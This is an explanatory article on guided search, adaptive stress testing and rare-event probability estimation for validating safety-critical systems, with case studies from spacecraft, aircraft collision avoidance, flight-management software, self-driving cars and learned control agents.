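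- A script that evaluated the spacecraft's radio link to Earth contained a bug. Four of the most common features led to it, and three of them directly controlled the communications part of the scenario.
- Another script was too strict in checking whether the spacecraft pointed safely relative to the sun.
- In some runs, the spacecraft configured its hardware in ways that the operating rules classed as risky, or failed to complete required configuration steps. The team was still investigating these when it published.

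Two of the three groups were therefore errors in the test scripts. Searching by score naturally leads to this, because when a script wrongly reports a problem, the affected scenarios score well and the search produces more like them. Barltrop and colleagues took the script errors as evidence that the method works. It did find real mistakes after fewer than 100 tests, but the trial confirmed no flaw in Dawn itself.

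### Collision avoidance: TCAS and ACAS X

The most thorough published use of guided search in aviation concerns ACAS X, the collision avoidance system whose prototypes Lee and colleagues tested. ACAS X succeeds TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The United States began requiring such equipment on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

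TCAS applies a long list of if-then rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. ACAS X uses a table that contains a score for every possible order in every situation, and it issues the order with the best score. Its designers computed the table by working backward in time from a collision, using probabilities for what the aircraft and pilots might do next. To keep the table small, the version that replaces TCAS reduces the horizontal situation to one number, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

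A simulated test of either system needs a supply of realistic encounters. Katz and colleagues explain that the models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers extracted encounters from these tracks and fitted two *Bayesian networks*, statistical models that represent how variables depend on one another. One network generates the starting situation and reproduces patterns such as that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. The other generates each aircraft's behavior from one time step to the next.

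Lee and colleagues used this model for their two-aircraft tests. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, and a failure was again a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every order but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to any later change. During the first delay they kept flying as they had intended. The sensors had no noise. The adaptive stress testing algorithm could therefore vary only what the pilots did on their own initiative, such as turning or climbing when no order was in force.

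The delays matter because aircraft take time to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 80 feet per second when it receives an order to level off. It climbs 400 feet during the five-second delay. The simulated pilot then slows the climb at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which takes another ten seconds and 400 feet. ACAS X typically issues its first order 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, so leveling off can use up much of the available time.

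### Near collisions between two aircraft

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. For each of the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or whether none was possible from its starting conditions.

In several of the 18 encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the first delay. In one, ACAS X ordered the higher aircraft to climb. Before its pilot responded, the aircraft had dropped below the other one, so the climb brought them closer together. ACAS X then reversed the order, but the next delay left too little time. The aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

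Other near collisions began with a fast turn, which quickly shortened the time to closest approach. Sometimes a pilot maneuvered hard against an order before obeying it, although ACAS X resolved most of these cases. Sometimes one of two aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived toward the other as they were about to pass.

Lee and colleagues judged that the sudden maneuvers were even rarer than their model implied. The simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before it issues any order. The designers could make the system intervene earlier to guard against sudden maneuvers, but it would then issue more unnecessary orders on ordinary flights.

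Random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time, but it does find them when it can draw millions of different starting conditions. In simulations of nearly six million encounters from the radar-based model, a later ACAS X prototype had about one near collision per 5,700 encounters, a rate about 20% lower than that of TCAS. On another set of 75 million encounters, its rate was 17% lower than that of TCAS. The large random runs measured how much safer ACAS X was, and the guided search supplied detailed examples of how the remaining near collisions could happen.

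The simulator also could not produce some kinds of failure. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS order. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed TCAS after a fixed delay, so no search of this simulator could have found a crew that kept disobeying. A search also could not have found a failure that depended on sensor noise.

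### Three aircraft with conflicting orders

For encounters with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at the center, where they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. This figure is not comparable with the 18 for two aircraft, because the two-aircraft encounters were generated by the radar-based model instead of being arranged artificially.

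Some of these encounters revealed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. The two aircraft exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down. In the procedure Katz and colleagues describe, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other aircraft then picks a compatible maneuver.

This works for two aircraft, but three can make pairwise agreements that cannot all be carried out. Suppose A agrees to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. A then receives a message from B not to descend and one from C not to climb, and B and C each receive the same two instructions from the other aircraft.

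Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In the encounters the search found, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave all of them the same vertical rate, so they continued toward each other without gaining vertical separation. In one example, following the orders led to a near collision after 38 seconds.

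The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about this problem and that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The rediscovery is still useful evidence about the method, because the search had only the compiled software and no description of the coordination procedure's weaknesses. Unlike the sudden dives, this defect doesn't require a pilot to do anything reckless once the orders arrive, and the developers can fix the coordination rules without making the system issue more orders on ordinary flights.

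### Where one system fails and the other succeeds

A more specific concern was that ACAS X, even if safer than TCAS on average, might cause near collisions that TCAS would have prevented. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such cases by running both systems side by side. They penalized scenarios in which a pilot accelerated hard against an order, because the ACAS X team already knew about those and wanted more interesting ones.

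Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, each for three hours on one processor. The search returned the ten best paths for each encounter, or 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained a near collision under ACAS X, from only 10 different starting conditions. A reverse search, for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, found 39 paths from 22 starting conditions.

| System that fails | Encounters searched | Paths with a near collision | Different starts |
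|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

This agrees with random sampling, which also favors ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues found the agreement reassuring. But the counts are weak evidence of how large the difference is, because paths from the same start can be variations of one failure. The number of failures a search finds also depends on both how easy they are to reach and how often they would occur.

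In one encounter, orders from ACAS X caused the near collision. The aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but at that speed the vertical gap shrinks by 700 feet during a five-second delay, and the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its order in the original direction, which now brought them back together. TCAS stayed silent in the same encounter, and the aircraft crossed and separated.

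In two other encounters, both systems issued orders, but only TCAS issued them early enough. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary orders, and it issued about half as many alerts as TCAS in one large set of simulated encounters. The paired search showed that this delay is a disadvantage in encounters with high vertical speeds or late turns. Sharp turns also make it harder to estimate the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, which is the only horizontal information in the ACAS X table.

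TCAS had a different weakness. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its orders just as they crossed. Each order was out of date by the time the pilots acted on it. TCAS reversed the orders, the aircraft crossed again during the next delay, and a third crossing ended in a near collision. ACAS X ordered the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and did not reverse the orders. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may have helped. Both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in 25-foot steps, and ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

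The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used paired stress testing as one of several tools for validating the safety of ACAS X, which it was developing. Other researchers applied formal verification to core parts of the system, generally with simpler models of aircraft and pilots. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the development team, and they write that the results contributed to the certification case. In September 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

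### Flight-management software

A flight management system guides an airliner along its route. Its trajectory predictor turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path of straight lines and curves. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor that was still in development. The team came from Stanford University, NASA and the manufacturer GE.

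Their failure condition was a consistency check. The length of a circular arc must equal its radius times its angle, so they compared that product with the length in the predictor's output. They counted a difference of more than 10 feet as a failure and used the size of the difference as the score. They also rewarded larger errors so that the search would look for severe failures as well as likely ones.

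The tests used flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints, and the search chose the waypoints and the wind. Moss and colleagues compared the search with random sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the distribution of tests to resemble the best ones so far. They also drew routes from the navigation database that the developers already used for testing. Each method had 5,000 runs.

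| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The guided search produced nearly 900 times as many failures as random sampling, but it found its first failure only about twice as soon. After a few hundred runs, it began to exploit the failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the results differ only slightly. Many of the failures came from flight plans that contained the same waypoint twice in a row. A team that only wanted to learn about duplicate waypoints could have used random sampling.

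The search found failures that random sampling missed, in which two consecutive waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predictor drew a curve that continued about three nautical miles past its intended end. A check that rejects duplicate waypoints would not catch this case.

The navigation database produced no failures, so the defect may be hard to trigger with standard routes. Moss and colleagues had tested the predictor by itself and did not know whether an aircraft would follow the faulty curve. They proposed running each failure through the complete flight management system in simulation, with models of the aircraft and its controls, before deciding how serious it was.

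### Adding probabilities

Adaptive stress testing favors likely failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are. For the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, Lee and colleagues report a probability density of $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$. This density describes one exact path, so it isn't the probability of a near collision, which would also include the many similar paths that fail. Its value would also change if vertical speed were measured in feet per minute instead of feet per second.

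Lipkis and Agogino of NASA's Ames Research Center addressed this problem in 2023 in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. They warn that people can easily mistake such densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Their method first learns which disturbances lead to failure from any starting position. It then samples new scenarios around those disturbances and corrects for having made failures more common.

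One test of the method used a simplified landing in which gusts push an aircraft sideways and the aircraft does not correct its path. The problem is simple enough that the true failure probability can be calculated, and it is about $4.0 \cdot 10^{-13}$. Random sampling would need more than a trillion landings on average to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million further samples, the method estimated the probability at $3.3 \cdot 10^{-13}$, which is 19% too low.

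The estimate's standard error was $1.4 \cdot 10^{-13}$, more than 40% of the estimate, so its closeness to the true value was partly luck. Lipkis and Agogino also found that the method consistently underestimates the risk when the learning stage is incomplete, which in safety work is more dangerous than overestimating it.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applied a different estimation method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The simulator could show the network images of approaches that would be dangerous to fly. The probability estimate weighted each failure by the modeled likelihood of its approach angle and distance.

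### Current use by NASA and aviation regulators

The FAA's work on ACAS X is still the best-documented use of adaptive stress testing by an aviation regulator. Katz and colleagues call validation a critical step toward regulatory acceptance. They consider flight tests essential alongside simulation, which may miss some of the complexity of real operations.

They also point out that new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, may have too little flight data for an accurate encounter model, so engineers have to rely on expert judgment to build one. A search using that model could still find failures, but its ranking of them by likelihood would depend on the experts' judgment.

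For spacecraft, the method is at an earlier stage. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) calls adaptive stress testing an emerging approach and recommends it for simple simulations that need little computing power, where an algorithm has to pass basic checks before engineers spend money on more realistic ones. When a realistic test takes two hours, as Dawn's did, it makes sense to do most of the searching in a faster simulator.

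*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that can adapt their own behavior, reports that NASA centers, including JPL, are exploring adversarial simulation tests for highly autonomous systems. Testing every behavior of such a spacecraft is infeasible. Simulators can run far more scenarios than before, but according to the roadmap, they quickly produce more output than engineers can review by hand.

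## What has guided search found in self-driving cars?

Carmakers took up evolutionary search in the early 2000s to test features that assist a human driver. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (2004), Bühler and Wegener, the latter at DaimlerChrysler, tested software that parks a car. The search generated parking situations, had the software calculate a maneuver for each one, and scored the maneuver's quality. In *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing*, Wegener and Bühler compared a score based on a distance with one based on an area, and the search converged faster with the area-based score. This may be because an area can reflect the whole maneuver, while a distance usually describes one moment of it.

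These tests covered one function in a confined space. Later searches added weather and road shapes, then other traffic, and eventually tested complete driving systems.

### Describing the dangerous conditions

Lionel Briand's group at the University of Luxembourg wanted to give engineers more than a list of failed tests. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an emergency braking system that uses a camera to recognize pedestrians. Each scenario had nine variables: the road shape, precipitation, fog, visibility, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. A scenario was a failure if the system recognized a pedestrian in front of the car with more than 50% certainty but the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

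Their method alternates between evolutionary search and a *decision tree*, a series of simple questions that sorts scenarios into groups:

1. Run an evolutionary search for five generations, starting with 100 varied scenarios.
2. Label every scenario simulated so far as a failure or a success.
3. Build a tree that separates the two, with questions such as "Does the pedestrian move faster than 7.2 km/h?"
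4. Search for another five generations inside each group in which failures are the majority, then return to step 2.

Each simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, and each search ran for 24 hours. Over 15 runs, the method found 731 distinct failures, compared with 411 for the same evolutionary search without the tree. Part of the gain came from producing more distinct scenarios, 1,045 compared with 708. The share of those scenarios that were failures rose less, from 58% to 70%. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not compare either method with random testing.

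The tree also describes where failures lie in the input space. The first trees marked an average of 17.2% of that space as dangerous, and the last ones marked 3.5%. The last trees correctly classified 89% of the failures, but the method had built the trees from those same scenarios.

In one dangerous region, a car travels faster than about 36 km/h around a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 meters while a pedestrian crosses slowly from a particular part of the roadside. Engineers at IEE, the company that worked with the group, found this plausible because pedestrians on a curve enter the camera's view late. They suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning to drivers. Early trees had not marked curves as dangerous because an error in a sensor output had caused some collisions to count as safe. As with the test scripts for the Dawn spacecraft, the search helped find a fault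 in the testing setup.

### Searching complete driving systems

Much of the published research on complete self-driving systems tests Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects nearby objects, predicts their movements and plans a path. Companies have used it on public roads, and researchers can run it without Baidu's permission.

*AV-FUZZER*, by Li, Li and colleagues, searched over the maneuvers of other vehicles, which could change speed, follow a lane or change lanes. The score was the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop comfortably. When the evolutionary search found a near miss, it paused to try close variations of that scenario. When the score stopped improving, it restarted with maneuvers as different as possible from those already tried.

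In 20 hours of simulation, split equally between a freeway and a city street, this search found 13 safety violations in Apollo 3.5, compared with 5 for adaptive stress testing and 1 for random testing. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result of adaptive stress testing to reinforcement learning, which relies on encountering similar situations repeatedly and so needs a lot of data in a detailed simulator.

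The 13 violations were of five types. In one type, another car overtook Apollo and cut in, and Apollo slowed down too late to avoid hitting it from behind. Li and colleagues found a similar real crash in a report Pony.ai had filed in California. In another type, Apollo planned a long curve around two slow cars. It kept to this plan when one of them sped up, and hit the other while driving between lanes. A further 180 hours of searching produced 46 more violations, all variants of the same five types. Random testing found only one type in 200 hours.

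Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, varied weather, lighting, and the behavior of vehicles and pedestrians. Their tool, AutoFuzz, trains a small neural network on earlier tests to predict which new scenarios will cause a violation. It then adjusts less promising scenarios to raise the predicted chance of a violation. In four driving situations, it found 10% to 39% more distinct collisions or departures from the lane or road than the best competing search.

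One of the crashes shows how narrow the conditions for a failure can be. The tested car was following another vehicle when a pedestrian crossed the road. When the vehicle in front was moving at 3 meters per second, it hid the pedestrian for too long, and the tested car hit them. When it was moving at 4 meters per second, the tested car detected the pedestrian earlier and braked. At 2 meters per second, the tested car detected the pedestrian late but was moving slowly enough to stop.

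AutoFuzz also found 76 distinct collisions in Apollo 6.0 in 240 simulations, while the search by Li and colleagues found 16. Zhong and colleagues observed that the older search got stuck on one kind of crash and explored too little. It had clearly won in its creators' own tests, so its poor result here is a reason for caution about rankings of search methods. The two teams also counted differently, and Zhong and colleagues called two violations distinct if enough of the input values differed, so their 76 collisions may have far fewer causes.

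Newer search methods are designed to make better use of each simulation. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method that estimates which surrounding vehicles influenced the tested car and changes their behavior first. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) describes a two-stage search of Apollo that looks for conflicts between vehicles and then for collisions.

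### Collisions that Apollo did not cause

A simulated driver who ignores the tested car will sometimes hit it from behind. A tester who checks only for contact will count the collision as a failure, even though the software may not be at fault. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues addressed this by having a separate copy of Apollo drive each vehicle in the simulation. They reasoned that if two copies collide, at least one of them must have made a mistake.

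The DoppelTest tool varied the vehicles' routes and departure times, the pedestrians and the traffic-light timing. It favored scenarios in which vehicles came close together, had crossing routes, made many different decisions or broke rules. Each copy of the driving software received the other vehicles' exact positions, so the tests covered prediction and planning but not object recognition.

In 240 hours, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with violations in Apollo 7.0. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand and discarded 42 in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car. The remaining 123 came from eight types of bug:

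| Type of bug | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacting too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 33 |
| Failing to plan around a slow-moving obstacle | 19 |
| Predicting another road user's path incorrectly | 12 |
| Returning unsafely from the opposite lane | 9 |
| Ignoring a red light | 5 |
| Overtaking when it should yield | 2 |
| Finding no route although one exists | 2 |

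The red-light bug occurred when Apollo braked for a yellow light and stopped on top of the line. Because the front of the car was already past the line, the software no longer considered the signal and drove through the red light.

Huai and colleagues also ran random tests for 240 hours, with one copy of Apollo among vehicles that drove at constant speed and ignored everyone else. These tests produced 1,109 collisions, nearly nine times as many as DoppelTest. Apollo was not at fault in any of them, and in 1,097 the other vehicle hit it from behind.

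This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the random tests also used much cruder traffic. A fairer baseline would have chosen scenarios at random but still used Apollo to drive every vehicle. The guided search can also miss failures that depend on human driving habits, because copies of Apollo drive all the other vehicles.

### How much better than random testing?

The reported advantage of guided search varies widely. The smallest was in *SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which tested Apollo 6.0 on three maps of places in California. Its evolutionary search could change every property of an obstacle, including type, size, speed and route. It looked for collisions, speeding, slow lane changes, and acceleration or braking hard enough to make passengers uncomfortable. After removing duplicates, it found an average of 1,026 violations, 24% more than random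 testing.

*SafePlanner* (2026) reports a larger gain in a test of the planning part of a driving system. The guided method found 10 bugs, and random inputs found 4.

| Study | What counted | Random | Guided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Safety violations | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| *SafePlanner* | Bugs | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Almanee and colleagues | Collisions | 264 | 386 | 1.5 |
| Almanee and colleagues | All violations | 826 | 1,026 | 1.2 |
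| Huai and colleagues | Collisions that Apollo caused | 0 | 83 | Undefined |

The ratio of 13 is very uncertain because random search found only one failure. The two counts are also compatible with a true ratio of only about two.

Some of the variation comes from how often random tests fail. If a random test fails with probability $p$, a search can find at most $1/p$ times as many failures in the same number of tests, even if every test in the search fails. Li and colleagues' simulations took 3.6 minutes each, so random testing found one failure in about 330 tests, which left room for a large improvement. Almanee and colleagues' random testing produced a collision in about one of every seven tests, so the search could have produced at most about seven times as many.

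Apollo may have been so immature that any test would have found faults. That description fits one of the research systems that Zhong and colleagues tested, a neural network that steers directly from camera images. Their search found 575 distinct violations in 700 simulations, so even if every simulation had produced a new violation, the total would have been only 22% higher.

For Apollo, immaturity is a weaker explanation. Random tests produced failures far more often on version 6.0 than on the older version 3.5, whereas maturing software should fail less often. The test conditions differed more than the software did. Almanee and colleagues put up to 70 obstacles in a scenario and counted every collision, whoever caused it, while Li and colleagues looked for crashes in which Apollo had broken a safety rule. The 1,109 blameless collisions in Huai and colleagues' random tests suggest that crudely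 simulated traffic can produce a high failure rate by itself.

A high failure rate can't be the whole explanation either, since Almanee and colleagues' search stayed far below the limit of seven. They suggest the scores were partly responsible. The collision score used the obstacles' positions, which the search could change directly, and collisions rose by 46%. The score for slow lane changes measured only the tested car's behavior, and those violations rose by 8%. The search was also short. Each 12-hour run allowed about 675 tests, or 13 generations of 50 scenarios, and the first generation was random.

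Guided search therefore seems to help most in driving when failures are rare, the tester counts only failures that the software caused, and the score depends on something the search can change. Published comparisons rarely meet all three conditions. They also provide little evidence about mature commercial systems, whose failures should be much rarer than Apollo's in these tests.

### Reproducing and repairing the failures

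A failure is most useful to engineers when they can replay it. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that evolutionary search was better than random testing at making Apollo's emergency braking fail, but that many of the failures did not recur when the tests were rerun with the same settings. Apollo can behave differently in two identical tests, for instance by planning slightly later.

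The simulator can also create failures that could not occur on a road. Huai and colleagues point out that in a simulator used for earlier searches, a vehicle told to go from 5 to 10 meters per second would change speed instantly, so the driving software had to respond to a movement no real driver could make.

Zhong and colleagues then used the crashes they found to improve the neural network that steers from camera images. For each of four driving situations, they took up to 100 crash scenarios, had a more capable program drive through them, and trained the network on the successful drives. The retrained network avoided 75 to 100 of 100 other crashes from the same situation. Because the test included only crashes that the old network had failed to avoid, it does not show whether retraining introduced new failures elsewhere.

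### Safety standards and current practice

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, including the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Guided search is one way to find such scenarios, but the standard leaves the choice of methods open.

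UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. Its guidance models how such a driver would respond to events such as another car cutting in, and uses the result to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they can show it is accurate enough. The regulation does not require them to use an algorithm that searches for failures.

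Waymo uses a similar benchmark in its published collision avoidance tests, comparing its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. The test scenarios come from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert judgment. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces camera images and laser-scanner data, and engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

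Engineers can use such a simulator to test events that no car in the fleet has recorded, but it does not by itself determine which events to test or how often they occur on real roads.

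## How can tests chosen to fail still yield a failure probability?

Adaptive stress testing produced a failure in 88% of its runs on the flight-management software, but that doesn't mean 88% of real flight plans would fail. A tester can still recover the real rate by tracking how much more often each scenario came up in testing than it would in operation.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a self-driving car meets a wet curve on one trip in 1,000 and crashes on 10% of those trips, but never crashes on any other trip. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random trips have only about a 10% chance of including a crash. If the tester instead puts a wet curve into half of 1,000 simulated trips, about 50 will end in a crash. Wet curves are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1/500 of a crash:

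$$\frac{50 \times \frac{1}{500}}{1{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

This method is *importance sampling*. The tester draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution* $q$ instead of the disturbance model $p$, and multiplies each failure by a weight:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\notin\psi\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The estimate is unbiased because $q$ cancels when we average over all the scenarios that the tester might draw:

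$$\int \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}\,p(x)\,dx = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

In the wet-curve example, the standard error is about 14% of the failure rate. Random sampling would need about 530,000 trips to match that.

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as in real operation. Every weight would then equal $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single test would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing the failure set and its probability, so in practice testers approximate it with a guided search.

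### Failures that the search overlooks

The cancellation works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur. Suppose the car also crashes on 10% of trips through dense fog, which is as common as wet curves. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. If the tester never simulates fog, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000 however many tests they run. The standard error still shrinks with more tests, so the wrong estimate looks increasingly certain.

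Simulating fog very rarely is hardly better. If one test in 100,000 has fog, each foggy crash gets a weight of 100, but a campaign of 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of including a foggy crash. About 999 campaigns in 1,000 will give an estimate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and the remaining one will give about 1 in 10. The estimate is still unbiased, because the average over all campaigns is correct, but almost every tester will underestimate the risk by half.

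Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed this in a simulation of a controller that keeps a pendulum upright (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). The pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method, one of the searches in the flight-management tests, learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten repetitions, its estimates of the failure probability averaged 54% too low and hardly varied, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

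A partial remedy is a *defensive mixture*. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the tests from a distribution $s$ suggested by the search, and the rest from the disturbance model:

$$q(x) = \alpha\, s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x), \qquad \text{so} \quad w(x) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, no weight can exceed 2. A campaign of 1,000 tests still has only a 5% chance of including a foggy crash, but one such crash now raises the estimate to about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. This limit also lets the tester calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that allows for failures the search missed.

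### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides the path to a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For two aircraft, the steps can be shrinking miss distances:

1. Simulate 1,000 encounters from the disturbance model and find the distance that the closest 100 stay within, say 8,000 feet.
2. Copy each of those 100 encounters ten times.
3. Change the copies at random. Reject any change that takes the aircraft outside 8,000 feet, and accept the others by a rule that keeps the copies distributed as the disturbance model would have them within that limit.
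4. Find the distance that the closest 100 of the new encounters stay within, say 4,000 feet, and repeat until the required distance is a collision.

The failure probability is the product of the steps. If each has a probability of 0.1 and there are six of them, it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.000001.$$

If the encounters at every level were independent, these 6,000 simulations would give a standard error of about 23% of the rate. Random sampling would need more than 18 million simulations to be as accurate. In practice, splitting needs more than 6,000, because the copies start out identical and the tester has to change each one many times.

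Splitting can also miss failures when its score is misleading. A dangerous encounter that looks safe early on may not be among the closest 100, and the later levels then have no copies of it. Even with a good score, the random changes may cover the failure set poorly. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified the car's controller for a range of starting positions, but only with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million. The failure set had a very irregular shape, and the average squared error of splitting was more than twice that of random sampling.

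Their own method replaces the sharp cutoff at each level with a gradual penalty. It also uses the score's gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) and a neural network that reshapes the space of scenarios to make it easier to explore. On the hill problem, the method's squared error was about 40% of random sampling's.

The gains were larger for a simulated rocket landing in wind, a problem with 100 variables. For a rocket that failed 24 times in 100,000 landings, the squared error was 11 times smaller than with random sampling. For one that failed 2.3 times in 100,000, it was about 108 times smaller. Random sampling would need roughly 11 and 108 times as many simulations to be as accurate, because its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of simulations. These ratios are approximate because they come from only ten repetitions.

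### DeepMind's 2018 study of learned agents

Most of these methods need a score to guide them toward failure, but in 2018 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked with tests that returned only pass or fail. They studied agents that had learned by trial and error, including the simulated humanoid that almost never fell. Fitting a proposal to that agent's own failures would have taken far more episodes than training it did.

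They instead used earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. During training, they had recorded each episode's initial condition and outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. Without running any new episodes, they trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given initial condition.

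To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a large batch of ordinary starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. In a driving simulator, each batch had 1,000 starts, where a start was the shape of a track and a failure was hitting a wall. For the humanoid, each batch had 10,000 starts, where a start was a standing pose. Only the ranking of the starts matters, so a predictor that puts every risk ten times too high would choose the same tests.

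To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. The best proposal in this setting is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)},$$

where $f_*(x)$ is the true probability of failure from start $x$. The square root appears because the outcome still depends on chance after the tester has fixed the start. If one start always fails and an equally common one fails 1% of the time, the best plan tests the first 10 times as often as the second, not 100 times. Uesato and colleagues put their predictor in place of $f_*$. They drew starts from the ordinary distribution and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk.

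| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 in driving and about 3,100 for the humanoid. It reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate with 95% confidence by factors of only 14 and 34. Training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Including training, the time to find a failure fell by factors of 27 and 61. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

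One dangerous start is enough to find a failure, but estimating the failure rate requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes much to it. Suppose one start in a million always fails, while every other start fails one time in a million. The total rate is about two in a million. A tester who knows the bad start can produce a failure in one test, while random testing takes 500,000 tests on average. But half of all failures come from ordinary starts, and no choice among those starts makes failures more frequent. Knowing the bad start therefore only halves the number of tests needed to measure the total rate to a given precision.

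The predictor also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a tester could not rank those 36 against each other. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

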